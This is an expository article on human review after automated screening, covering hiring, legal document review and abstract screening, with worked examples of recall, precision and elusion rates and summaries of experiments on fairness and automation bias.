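# Human review after automated screening when reviewers cannot inspect the filter

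## How automated screening and human review fit together

In automated screening, a model or fixed rule, called the *filter*, sorts a large pool of people or documents before a person looks at any of them. That person, the *reviewer*, then judges the items that get through, which make up the *passed set*. The items the filter removes go into the *rejected pile*. Employers screen job applications this way, public agencies screen job seekers, law firms screen emails they must search for a lawsuit, and research teams screen abstracts for literature reviews.

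An advert for a junior frontend engineer, a programmer who builds the visible part of websites, drew 34,493 applicants on the recruitment platform micro1. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) used the vacancy for an experiment (two of the four authors work at micro1). They randomly assigned 25,536 of the applicants to a track that began with a 30 to 40 minute interview with a language model. About a quarter finished it. The platform scored each finished interview and gave a pass label to the 287 people who cleared a fixed threshold on technical skills, soft skills, experience and an automated proctoring check. Recruiters then chose 35 people to meet the hiring manager.

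Nothing in the software stopped the recruiters from choosing somebody else. The platform forwarded all 25,536 applications, including those of the 19,133 people who never did the interview. In practice, Aka and colleagues report, recruiters ignored the people who had dropped out and concentrated on those who had completed the interview and passed. It is easy to see why: at one minute each, 25,536 applications come to about 425 hours of reading, or more than ten working weeks, to fill 35 slots. Nor were the dropouts obviously the weaker candidates. Once the researchers accounted for résumé score and other recorded characteristics, a candidate's predicted chance of passing the interview did not help to explain who dropped out. (That is fairly weak evidence, since the prediction came from a model trained only on people who did finish.)

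### Which items a reviewer can reach

Under a *hard cut*, items below a threshold never reach a reviewer, who sees only the passed set. Lawyers have long worked this way when a lawsuit obliges each side to hand over its relevant documents. They run a list of search terms over the archive and read only the documents that match. They presume the rest, called the null set, to be irrelevant (Grossman and Cormack, 2020, *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*). Large employers often do something similar with scores. In the data that Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, models from the vendor pymetrics split applicants at 0.5 into "recommend" and "do not recommend".

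In a *ranked queue*, the filter orders the whole pool and removes nothing. The reviewer starts at the top, and which items they see depends on where they stop. Grossman and Cormack recommend a version called continuous active learning, in which the reviewer's decisions on the top-ranked documents retrain the model, which then reorders the rest. The cycle continues until very few of the top remaining documents are relevant and those few are neither new nor important.

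Research teams use similar tools to screen abstracts. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted literature reviews, requires a trial on a pilot set, a target for the share of relevant studies found (95%, for instance), an explicit stopping rule, and a record of every *override*, meaning a reviewer's decision against the model's recommendation. In recent evaluations that the guidelines cite, the tools saved roughly 49% to 87% of the screening work at the 95% target, though under benchmark conditions. All of that saving comes from leaving the abstracts below the stopping point unread. A ranked queue therefore excludes those abstracts much as a hard cut would, except that a reviewer can still decide to read further.

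With an *attached score*, the reviewer sees every item with the model's score or recommendation. Another experiment by Aka and colleagues came close to this. It covered 1,108 candidates for four jobs, all of whom had finished the AI interview. Every recruiter saw an automated résumé score, and some also saw a report on the interview. No recruiter had more than 266 candidates, few enough to evaluate each application in detail. Recruiters could consider everyone in the pool, so a good candidate could be lost only through a recruiter's own judgment. However, 4,323 people had applied for those jobs, and those who did not finish the interview were not included in the experiment.

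Real tools mix these arrangements. The *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), a browser tool for screening abstracts, has a language model estimate each record's probability of belonging in the review. The user then sets the threshold with a slider that shows how many records would be included and excluded. In the manual stage, the reviewer sees the probability, the model's reasons and highlighted passages next to the abstract. The paper argues that this keeps the final decisions under human control. That seems right for the records a person goes on to read. For the rest, the person only chooses the threshold, and the counts can't show how many of the excluded records are relevant.

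The formal arrangement is a poor guide to what happens in practice. The micro1 vacancy was formally close to an attached score, since recruiters received every application along with any scores that existed, but the volume of applications made it function as a hard cut. Anyone trying to work out which arrangement a workplace has in practice should probably ask how many items each reviewer gets, and how much time, before asking what the software permits.

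### What the reviewer cannot see

Which items get human review is a separate question from what the reviewer can see. A reviewer may be unable to see the rejected items, the criteria the filter used to remove them, or the score it gave each item. People tend to group these limits under the word "opaque", but any one of them can occur without the others.

The micro1 recruiters, for instance, had scores without the full reasons behind them. They saw a rating for each skill and a composite score from 0 to 100, while the prompts and the formula that produced those numbers belonged to the company. The report did include a link to the video and transcript of the interview, which would have let a recruiter check a rating against what the candidate said. According to Aka and colleagues, recruiters mostly didn't use it. The hiring manager at the end of the process was in a different position again,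 with a shortlist and no score. That manager received a calendar invitation with a résumé, and saw neither the AI report nor the thousands of people who had fallen away earlier. (The researchers wanted it that way, to keep the final judgment blind.)

Lawyers who use keyword search in a lawsuit are in the opposite position from the micro1 recruiters. They may have written the search terms themselves, so they know the criterion exactly, and there is no hidden score because a document either matches or doesn't. But they don't see the documents that failed to match. The process is more open at Huntress, a cybersecurity company that gets between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per role. According to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates*, staff there set the weight of each job requirement in the score and check low matches as well as top ones. They can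 therefore see part of the criteria and some of the candidates the tool ranked poorly.

Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, is an extreme case of reviewers being unable to inspect the filter. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 of the agency's candidate-vacancy records from 2017 to 2022. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's requirements into filters and keywords, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns a subset of profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist from those. The vendor did not disclose its matching method or weights to the agency or the auditors. The agency kept no record of the keywords or filters its analysts used, or of which candidates each search excluded.

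A law firm normally keeps its null set, the documents its filter excluded from review, on a server, so somebody can sample it later if the other side objects. In Barcelona, nobody could reconstruct a particular search afterwards to find out whom it had left out. Reviewers may not notice this difference while they work, but exclusions can be checked later only if there is a record of them. This is also relevant to legal duties of human oversight, such as those the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems in employment, because a person can't oversee exclusions they have no way of seeing.

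The remedies also differ. Publishing the criteria does not give reviewers access to the rejected cases, and showing them a score does not explain how the model produced it. A reviewer who can see the rejected cases, however, may find a mistake without understanding the model.

### Recall, precision and the elusion rate

Three numbers measure how well a filter works. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 are qualified. The filter passes 200 people, 70 of whom are qualified.

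| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed set | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Rejected pile | 30 | 670 | 800 |
| Whole pool | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of items worth finding that the filter passes (70 of the 100 qualified people, or 70%). *Precision* is the share of passed items that should have passed (70 of 200, or 35%). The *elusion rate* is the share of the rejected pile that should have passed (30 of 800, or 3.75%). The term comes from legal document review. The Sedona Conference (2024), a legal research institute, notes in its draft glossary that people usually estimate the rate by reviewing a random sample of the rejected pile. Multiplying the rate by the size of the pile gives the number missed, here 3.75% of 800, or 30.

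This filter has lost nearly a third of the qualified people, even though its elusion rate is only 3.75%. The rate is low mainly because the rejected pile is big and most of the people in it are unqualified. The rarer the relevant items are, the more misleading a low elusion rate becomes. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives the example of a pool in which 1% of items are relevant. An audit showing that the missed relevant items make up no more than 0.5% of that pool guarantees a recall of only 50%.

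Raising the threshold generally increases precision and lowers recall, and lowering it does the reverse, according to *Review validation statistics*, a help page from Relativity, which sells document-review software. If the filter in the table passed 400 people instead of 200, and 90 of them were qualified, recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 22.5%. A recruiter reading the larger set would see a higher proportion of unsuitable candidates and might well complain that the filter had got worse.

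A better model can improve both precision and recall. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) simulated two screens on 1,000 pairs of résumés and jobs. A keyword screen had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.45, while a screen that compared meanings had 0.89 and 0.92. The paper describes the keyword screen as losing "nearly half" of the qualified candidates, but a recall of 0.45 means that it lost 55%. Because these results are simulated, they provide little evidence about what any actual employer's filter misses. They do show how a screen can look respectable to a reviewer, because most of the candidates it passes are qualified, even though it has rejected more than half of the qualified candidates.

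The reviewer can work out only one of the three numbers, precision, from the passed set. Someone who reads all 200 passed applications and finds 70 qualified people knows that precision is 35%, but not how many qualified people the filter rejected. If it rejected none, recall is 100%. If it rejected 280, recall is 20% and the elusion rate is 35%, the same as the precision, so the filter did no better than random selection. The reviewer can't distinguish these cases by rereading the 200 applications more carefully. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove more generally that labels from the passed set cannot establish any useful limit on how much the filter missed.

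Grossman and Cormack conclude that searchers often mistake high precision for high recall. They cite a 1985 study in which Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Across 51 requests, they had found 20% on average. Their precision was 79%, so most of what they read was relevant. The study is old and concerns keyword searches, not modern models. Later tests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found similarly low average recall for search terms in 2007 (22%) and 2008 (24%), but 57% in 2006.

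Even precision depends on the reviewer correctly judging who is qualified, which the table assumes. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, the second team will mark as relevant no more than about 70% of the documents that the first did. They therefore distinguish the filter's recall from the recall of the whole process, which they calculate by multiplying the filter's recall by the reviewer's. If a filter has 70% recall and the reviewer recognises 70% of the relevant items it passes on, the whole process finds 49% of the relevant items.

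Of the 100 qualified people among the 1,000 candidates, 49 therefore get through and 51 do not. The reviewer saw and rejected 21 of those 51. Explaining these rejections requires understanding how reviewers judge the candidates they see, and how a score or a shortlist changes that judgment. The filter removed the other 30 before the reviewer could see them, which raises the question of whether anything the filter has removed can be recovered.

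## What a second stage of review can recover in principle

After a hard cut, the filter's recall puts a ceiling on the recall of the whole process, which is the product introduced earlier:

overall recall = filter's recall × reviewer's recall on the passed set

In the pool of 1,000 applicants from the last section, the filter passed 70 of the 100 qualified people. A reviewer who recognises 90% of the qualified people they see will find 63 of those 70, so overall recall is 63%. Even a perfect reviewer would find only the 70, so extra time, better training or a second reader could raise recall to 70% at most. The other 30 qualified people are in the rejected pile.

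The formula holds even if the filter and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes, as long as the second number is the reviewer's recall among qualified people who passed the filter. This may be higher than the reviewer's recall among all qualified people. For example, if the filter and the reviewer both favour conventional résumés, the qualified people who pass will mostly be the ones the reviewer finds easy to recognise, so the reviewer will score higher on a test of the passed set than on a test of the whole pool.

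A reviewer can do much more about people the filter wrongly accepted. Of the 200 people who passed, 130 were unqualified, and a careful reviewer could turn all of them away, which would raise precision from 35% to 100%. Review after a hard cut can therefore correct wrongful acceptances but not wrongful rejections. This helps people wrongly flagged for a fraud investigation, because the reviewer can clear them, but not qualified job applicants who were screened out, because the reviewer never sees them.

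The same limit applies to a ranked queue at the point where the reviewer stops reading. If the filter instead attaches a score to each item, there is no such limit, provided the reviewer actually looks at every item.

### Two pools that look the same to the reviewer

A reviewer can't work out the filter's recall from the passed applications alone. The same 200 passed applications could leave either 30 or 130 qualified people among the 800 rejected, so an estimate of recall could be far off.

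| | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the passed set | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Qualified people in the rejected pile | 30 of 800 | 130 of 800 |
| Qualified people in the whole pool | 100 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Precision | 35% | 35% |
| Elusion rate | 3.75% | 16.25% |
| Filter's recall | 70% | 35% |

A reviewer who estimates recall from the 200 applications will get the same answer for both pools, so the estimate will be wrong for at least one of them. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is 52.5%, which is 17.5 points off for either pool.

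Reviewers who can see the filter's scores can put a lower bound on its recall if they assume that people with higher scores are at least as likely to be qualified as people with lower ones. Suppose only 5 of the 50 lowest-scoring people in the passed set are qualified. Then, ignoring sampling error, at most about 10% of the rejected pile, or 80 people, can be qualified. Recall is therefore at least 70 out of 150, or 47%, which rules out the second pool. But the passed set can't confirm the assumption, because the assumption is about people the filter removed.

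### Working out recall from prevalence

The two pools differ in *prevalence*, the share of the whole pool that is qualified. It is 10% in the first and 20% in the second, and this is the only extra fact a reviewer needs. The number of qualified people who passed is precision times the size of the passed set. The number of qualified people altogether is prevalence times the size of the pool. Dividing one by the other gives

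recall = precision × pass rate / prevalence

where the pass rate is the share of the pool that the filter passes, here 20%. For the first pool this is 0.35 × 0.20 / 0.10, or 70%. For the second it is 0.35 × 0.20 / 0.20, or 35%.

An employer can measure what the filter loses without understanding how it works. But the estimate of prevalence has to come from a source the filter hasn't affected, such as a random sample of all the applications. Sampling the rejected pile, which a later section covers, supplies the same information. Last year's figure works only if the pool hasn't changed since. The people judging the sample also need to use the same standard as the reviewer. If they are more lenient, the prevalence estimate will be too high and the filter will look worse than it is.

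Small samples give imprecise estimates of recall. If an employer draws 100 applications from the first pool and finds 10 qualified people, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. A prevalence between 7% and 13% puts recall between 54% and 100%. In a much larger pool with the same proportions, a draw of 1,000 would narrow that range to about 64% to 77%. Reading 1,000 extra applications takes substantial work, but the employer can plan for it.

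### How unfairness passes from one stage to the next

A filter's recall may also differ between groups of people. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) studied how such differences combine when one decision follows another. They started from equal opportunity, the standard that qualified people have the same chance of a positive decision whichever group they belong to, which here means equal recall across groups. They then allowed the chances to differ by some ratio at each stage and showed that the ratios multiply.

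Suppose a filter passes 80% of the qualified people in group A and 60% of those in group B, a ratio of 0.75. Of the qualified people who pass, the reviewer then recognises 90% from A and 72% from B, a ratio of 0.8. Overall, 72% of the qualified people in A and 43% of those in B get through both stages. The final ratio is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is worse than at either stage alone.

Because the effects of the stages multiply, one stage can also offset another, at least on average. In an example from Bower and colleagues, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs, and the same share of each group is qualified. With no adjustment, the expected number of minority hires is 0.2. If the company triples minority applicants' relative chances at the interview stage, this rises to 0.5. Tripling those chances at the hiring stage instead has the same effect. If the company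 triples them at the interview stage but the hiring stage cuts them to a third, the expected number is again 0.2.

After a hard cut, though, there is a limit to how much a reviewer can offset. In the 80% and 60% case above, recall for group B can't exceed 60% even if the reviewer accepts every qualified person from B who passed. To equalise the groups, the reviewer would have to bring A down to 60% by turning away qualified people from A. Bower and colleagues similarly note that if only one or two minority candidates get an interview, hiring all of them may still not produce a fair result.

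Their multiplication rule depends on an assumption they describe as "a bit troublesome". The rule measures the filter against the quality that matters at the end, which in hiring is whether the person would do the job well. A real screening stage may select for something else, such as a good résumé. Some people who would do the job well have bad résumés because nobody showed them how to write one. Qualified people from one group may therefore fare worse overall, even if the filter and the reviewer each treat the groups equally by their own standards.

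The assumption also affects the recall product. Suppose a vendor accurately reports that its filter passes 95% of people with strong résumés, but only 60% of the people who would do the job well have strong résumés. If the filter rejects everyone without a strong résumé, it passes only 57% (95% of 60%) of the people who would do the job well. The combined recall is then 57% multiplied by the reviewer's recall.

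Equal treatment at each stage can fail for a different reason when reviewers compare people with one another. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) used a definition of fairness based on individuals instead of groups, which requires that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. They considered a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Similar candidates can have similar chances of joining a team, and the manager can judge everybody within a team fairly. But if the company almost always puts minority hires on a team with a stronger majority colleague, they will rarely win the promotion. The company might do this with good intentions, for instance to give each minority hire a mentor.

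Their proof uses a starker case. A process divides people into teams and selects one team at random, so that each person has the same chance of selection. It then gives everyone on one particular team the top score and everyone on any other team a zero. Members of the same team are treated identically, but of two equally good people on different teams, one can get the top score and the other a zero. An auditor who checks each stage separately will find nothing wrong. Dwork and colleagues call this kind of checking naive auditing and argue that it can't uncover such systematic unfairness. They add that such a process would be easy to build on purpose.

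Auditing the whole process at once helps, but the result depends on whether the audit counts all applicants or only those hired. Suppose two similar candidates each have a 10% chance of being hired. Once hired, one has a 90% chance of promotion and the other has a 10% chance. Their chances of promotion differ by 80 points when measured from the day they start work, but by only 8 points (9% versus 1%) when measured from the day they apply.

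Dwork and colleagues propose that the first stage take account of how the later stage might judge people. Similar candidates should have similar chances of being placed in similar groups. This requires some agreement between the two stages in advance about how much a person's score may depend on the others in the group. If the score doesn't depend on the others at all, the problem goes away. That seems a fairly strong argument for asking reviewers to judge each application against a fixed standard rather than pick the best from each batch that a filter sends them.

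### When a longer shortlist lets the reviewer repair errors

The simplest way to raise the limit on how many qualified applicants a reviewer can find is to pass more people through the filter. In the last section, passing 400 of the 1,000 applicants instead of 200 raised the filter's recall from 70% to 90%. A reviewer who still recognises 90% of the qualified people they see would then find 81 instead of 63. But they would also have twice as much to read, and if the extra work cut their own recall to 70%, they would again find only 63.

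*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) analyses a case in which the length of the shortlist changes who gets selected as well as how many. The filter estimates each candidate's quality without bias, but its estimates are noisier for some groups than for others. An admissions office, for example, may judge applicants from its own country more accurately than applicants from abroad. The office usually doesn't know how the noise differs between groups, which is why the paper calls the variance implicit.

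In the model, both groups have the same spread of true quality. The filter ranks everyone by estimated quality and passes the top fraction. If it passes fewer than half of the pool, it passes a larger share of the group with noisier estimates, because noise makes estimates more extreme and some average people look brilliant. They take places from better candidates whose estimates were more accurate. If the process ends there, requiring the filter to pass equal shares of both groups always improves the average quality of those selected, except when it passes exactly half of the pool, because the shares are then already equal.

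A second stage changes this because the reviewer in the model sees the true quality of everybody on the shortlist and picks the best. The reviewer will discard some of the average people who looked brilliant, so the only serious error left is leaving a good candidate off the shortlist. In the paper's main example, the process finally selects 10% of the pool. When the shortlist held up to about 20% of the pool, equal shares brought large gains in quality, as high as 40% in some settings. When it held between 20% and 50%, equal shares lowered quality by no more than 2%. In general, the choice of first-stage rule mattered less as the shortlist grew.

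The result was similar for the scores of 384,977 candidates in an Indian university entrance exam. The researchers treated the real scores as true quality, added artificial noise (more for women than for men), and finally selected the top 2%. Equal shares improved the selection by up to 20% when the shortlist was short, and the advantage faded as the shortlist got longer.

These results favor longer shortlists, but they depend on a reviewer who makes no mistakes. A real interviewer's judgments are noisy too, perhaps for the same groups. Fairness at the first stage also doesn't guarantee fairness at the end. Emelianov and colleagues found that, as the shortlist grew, passing equal shares of each group through the filter could produce a larger gap between the groups in the final selection than ignoring groups. The likely reason is that the share taken from a group with noisier scores contains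 fewer of its best people, so the other group wins more of the places when the reviewer picks on true quality.

### Shortlists with a guaranteed number of qualified people

An employer may want a shortlist long enough to include a certain number of qualified people. The filter's scores are *calibrated* if 30% of people with a score of 0.3 are qualified, and likewise for every other score. With calibrated scores, choosing the length seems easy, because the employer could start from the highest score and work down the list, adding up scores until the total reaches the number required.

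Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022) showed in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* that a calibrated filter can produce a shortlist of badly the wrong size for a particular pool. Suppose there are two types of candidate, one certain to be qualified and the other with a 5% chance. A filter that can't distinguish them gives everybody the same score, which can be perfectly calibrated for the whole population. An employer wants five qualified people from a pool of 100. If the pool contains only the first type, a shortlist of 5 is enough. If it contains only the second, the employer needs all 100. The filter scores both pools the same way, so the size of its shortlist must be off by at least 47.5 people in one of them.

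Calibrated Subset Selection is therefore designed to give a guarantee about the average over many pools. It works with any filter that produces a score, but it needs a calibration set, a sample of past candidates already known to be qualified or unqualified.

For each possible threshold, the method calculates the share of the calibration set that is both above the threshold and qualified. It then chooses the highest threshold at which this share is at least k/m + ε, where k is the number of qualified people wanted, m is the size of the pool, and ε is a margin for sampling error. With n people in the calibration set and a tolerated failure rate of α, the margin is √(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

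For a pool of 100, a target of 5 qualified people and a failure rate of 10%, a calibration set of 10,000 people gives a margin of about 0.012, so the method aims for 6.2 qualified people per pool instead of 5. With 1,000 people in the calibration set it has to aim for 8.9, and with 100 people for about 17, so an employer with little data has more to read.

The researchers tested the method on US census records, with employment standing in for qualification, and set up the data so that about 20% of people were qualified. The shortlists met the target more than 90% of the time, the rate the theory requires. When the researchers made the filter less accurate, the shortlists got longer but still contained enough qualified people. Three common approaches that lack such a guarantee, including two that recalibrated the scores, fell short.

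This guarantee applies to the average over many pools, so some pools can still turn out badly. If the method only just met its target of five qualified people and candidates were independent of each other, about 12% of pools would yield two or fewer. Wang and colleagues also derive a bound for individual pools. If we allow a 10% chance of unlucky calibration data and a 10% chance of an unlucky pool, the bound for a target of five is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. For a target of 20 in a bigger pool, it guarantees at least 10 qualified people.

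More importantly, a shortlist may contain enough qualified people for the employer but only a small share of the qualified applicants. In the census simulation, a typical pool of 100 contained about 20 qualified people. A shortlist with five of them meets the target, but its recall is 25%. To guarantee a recall of 90%, the employer would need to set the target at 18, which requires knowing the prevalence of qualified people in the pool.

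The guarantee also requires a calibration set of correctly labeled, independent draws from the same population as the future pool. It doesn't cover changes in who applies or candidates who learn to write for the filter. An employer that knows outcomes only for the people it hired (the selective labels problem, discussed later) doesn't have such a set and would have to create one by evaluating people it would normally reject.

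*On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) showed that a calibrated filter can also shortlist the weaker members of a group and reject the stronger ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted, score 0.6 | 54 of 80 qualified | 6 of 20 qualified | 60 of 100 qualified |
| Rejected, score 0.4 | 21 of 50 qualified | 19 of 50 qualified | 40 of 100 qualified |

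The scores are perfectly calibrated overall, and the shortlisted people are more likely to be qualified than the rejected ones. In group B, however, 38% of the rejected people are qualified, compared with only 30% of the shortlisted ones. A reviewer sees the 20 people from group B on the shortlist but cannot know that the 50 rejected from that group were more likely to be qualified.

In census data, the chance of being exposed to this reversal was above 30% for people who were not US citizens and close to zero for people born in the US. The reversal was also more common when the filter used finer scores. It could affect less than 5% of people with 10 or fewer score levels, and more than 12% with 40. Okati and colleagues correct it by merging neighbouring score levels until the order is right within every group, which made shortlists only slightly longer in their tests. The correction assumes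 that the scores are calibrated and that somebody knows how likely the members of each group are to be qualified at each score, or can at least put limits on the error. This again requires labelled data from both sides of the threshold, which may be scarce for a small group.

These reversals also weaken the earlier shortcut of judging the people the filter rejected by the lowest-scoring people who passed. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that good classifiers rank people in roughly the right order overall, but Okati and colleagues show that this can be true of the whole pool and false for a group within it.

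### When narrowing the choice helps

A filter that lowers one factor in the recall product may raise the other. Suppose a reviewer faced with all 1,000 applications would get tired and recognise only 40% of the qualified people. With the filter, the same reviewer reads 200 applications and recognises 90% of the qualified people among them. Overall recall rises from 40% to 63%, even though the filter has removed 30 qualified people. A hard cut improves recall whenever the product is higher than the recall the reviewer would achieve alone.

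The best evidence that this can happen comes from research on *prediction sets*, where a model narrows the possible answers to a question and a person chooses among those that remain. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed forcing people to choose from the set and tested the idea in simulations. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) then tested it on 2,751 people recruited online, who made 194,407 judgments about which of 16 labels, such as kinds of animal or vehicle, matched a picture. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model's top answer was right 84.8%.

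The researchers built the sets using a technique called conformal prediction. The model gives each of the 16 labels a score. The researchers use 120 calibration pictures with known answers to find a cutoff that the correct label clears in, say, 95% of them. For a new picture, the set contains every label that clears the cutoff. A stricter cutoff gives shorter sets, but more of them will lack the correct answer.

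A person choosing from a set that lacks the correct answer is certain to be wrong. As with recall, accuracy is therefore a product: the share of sets that contain the correct answer, multiplied by the person's accuracy on those sets. If 95% of sets contain the correct answer, a person needs to be right on 80% of those to match the 76% accuracy they would have alone. Choosing among two or three labels is easier than choosing among 16, and in the experiment people did better with smaller sets that included the correct answer, except on the easiest pictures.

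In another version of the task, participants could pick "Other" and give a label from outside the set, which let them rescue cases in which the model had dropped the right answer. This option made them less accurate across the whole range of competitive cutoffs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that this happened because participants rescued fewer pictures whose correct label was missing from the set than they got wrong when the correct label was there. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) points out that a forced choice works without people having to learn when to trust the set.

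The guarantee for the sets has the same weakness as the guarantee for shortlists. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that the calibration pictures are correctly labeled and come from the same source as the new ones. This is easy to arrange for pictures of animals, but for job applicants it would require reliable judgments on a random sample of everyone who applies.

There are other reasons to be careful about applying this result to hiring. Each picture had one correct label, and the participants were members of the public who, on average, were worse at the task than the model. Experienced recruiters may or may not be worse than their filter, and few employers have the data to tell. Mistakes also have different consequences. Dropping the correct label leads to one wrong answer about a picture, whereas an employer whose filter drops a qualified person may still fill the job well from the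 rest of the shortlist, and in that case only the person dropped is harmed.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that giving reviewers more freedom to depart from the model must improve the outcome. Participants who could choose "Other" could see the picture and were allowed to disagree with the model, but on balance they disagreed when they should not have.

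## Experiments on reviewers who see a recommendation or score

When reviewers see a score, the number of the filter's mistakes that survive review depends on how closely they follow the score. Following it against one's own evidence is called *automation bias*. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is ignoring good advice because it comes from a machine. Experiments on hiring have found evidence of both.

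### Choosing among equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people in the US to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI whose racial bias the researchers controlled. They recruited 575 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and had usable data from 528. The candidates were applying for jobs in 16 occupations, eight well paid and "high status" (such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer) and eight badly paid and "low status" (such as housekeeper and usher).

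Each person worked through four scenarios. A scenario consisted of a job description and five résumés, all from men, and the person had four minutes to pick three for interview. Two of the candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Names and club memberships signalled their race. These four were about equally qualified: the researchers generated eight work histories per job with ChatGPT, had 40 other people rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him, which removed 15% of the total. (The AI never recommended him, so this probably removed some people who were ignoring the AI as well as people who weren't paying attention.)

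The first scenario had no AI advice. In the other three, each résumé came with a green tick or a red cross. The full résumés of candidates with a cross stayed on the screen as long as everyone else's. A neutral AI recommended one candidate of each race. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. For the moderately biased AI, the researchers ran the résumés through three real language models and copied the rate at which those models favored white candidates. They also tested the same bias in reverse.

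Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two of one race and one of the other. The main measure is a statistical model's estimate of how often the two were white.

| AI recommendations | White majority, high-status jobs | White majority, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
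| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favour non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The "up to 90%" figure in the paper's abstract applies to high-status jobs and a severely biased AI. It holds in both directions. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates, 91% of choices had a non-white majority. When the AI was moderately biased, people favoured white candidates at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the AI's.

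The 90% is not the share of interviews that went to the favoured race. A severely biased AI recommended two people and the participant had to choose three, so even someone who followed every recommendation gave the last place to a candidate with a red cross. In high-status jobs, a qualified candidate had about a 75% chance of an interview when there was no AI. When the AI severely favoured white candidates, that chance rose to about 95% for a white candidate and fell to about 55% for a non-white one, a very large gap of about 40 points between equally qualified people.

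The finding that people chose evenly without AI is less certain. In low-status jobs, 41% of choices had a white majority without AI, compared with 54% with a neutral AI, and the study was too small to tell whether this difference was real. The scenario without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness might have affected the comparison. But the neutral and biased scenarios came in random order, and the large effects of severe bias remain when the neutral scenario is the baseline.

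A bigger problem is that the candidates were so evenly matched that the result is hard to interpret. Nobody had to pass over a better candidate to follow the AI, which acted mainly as a tie-breaker. A participant with four suitable candidates and four minutes might take the advice simply because it was there. The only evidence against it was the racial pattern in the ticks and crosses. A Brookings commentary on the experiment says that people cannot adequately identify and mitigate AI bias. The experiment shows that participants failed to mitigate it, but not whether they missed the pattern or saw it and followed the advice anyway.

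The advice influenced even people who rated it poorly. After the task, Wilson and colleagues asked participants how good the recommendations had been. Among those who answered "poor", a severely biased AI that favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs lowered the chance of a white majority by about 45 percentage points, compared with no AI.

Among people who said the recommendations had not been important, severe bias that matched common stereotypes (white candidates for high-status jobs, non-white ones for low-status jobs) changed choices by only 4 points on average, while equally severe bias against the stereotypes changed them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people are better at resisting a bias they recognise. That is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and people who have just followed advice may misjudge how much it mattered.

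### Professionals choosing between unequal candidates

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make such decisions for a living, and their choices affected how much they were paid for taking part.

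The researchers first created applicants whose real performance they knew. They had 528 members of the public add up sets of four numbers for five minutes and play a trust game. In the game, each person received money, invested it at a threefold return and decided how much to send back to the lender. The researchers counted people who did many sums as good hires and people who sent back a lot as good borrowers.

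The researchers then trained models to predict this performance. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Each of the 1,411 professionals chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic one. The AI graded each applicant on every characteristic and overall, and the professionals could see both applicants throughout. People with the generic AI read in the instructions that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, while people with the fair AI read that relying on it would prevent discrimination on protected characteristics.

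People chose the applicant with the higher overall grade only about 55% of the time, even when that grade was two steps above the other applicant's. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always choosing the applicant with the higher grade. People with an AI earned no more than people without one.

Two descriptions of this result can sound contradictory, but both fit the data. The paper's abstract says that overseers were equally likely to follow fair and discriminatory advice, while an earlier account from the EU Policy Lab, also part of the Commission, says that they largely ignored the advice. The abstract compares the two kinds of AI with each other, and the earlier account compares people's choices with those they would have made by always following the AI. A person who chose between two applicants by tossing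 a coin would pick the one the AI graded higher 50% of the time, so 55% isn't much deference. People would reach roughly 55% if they followed the AI in one pair out of ten and decided the other nine on grounds unrelated to its grades.

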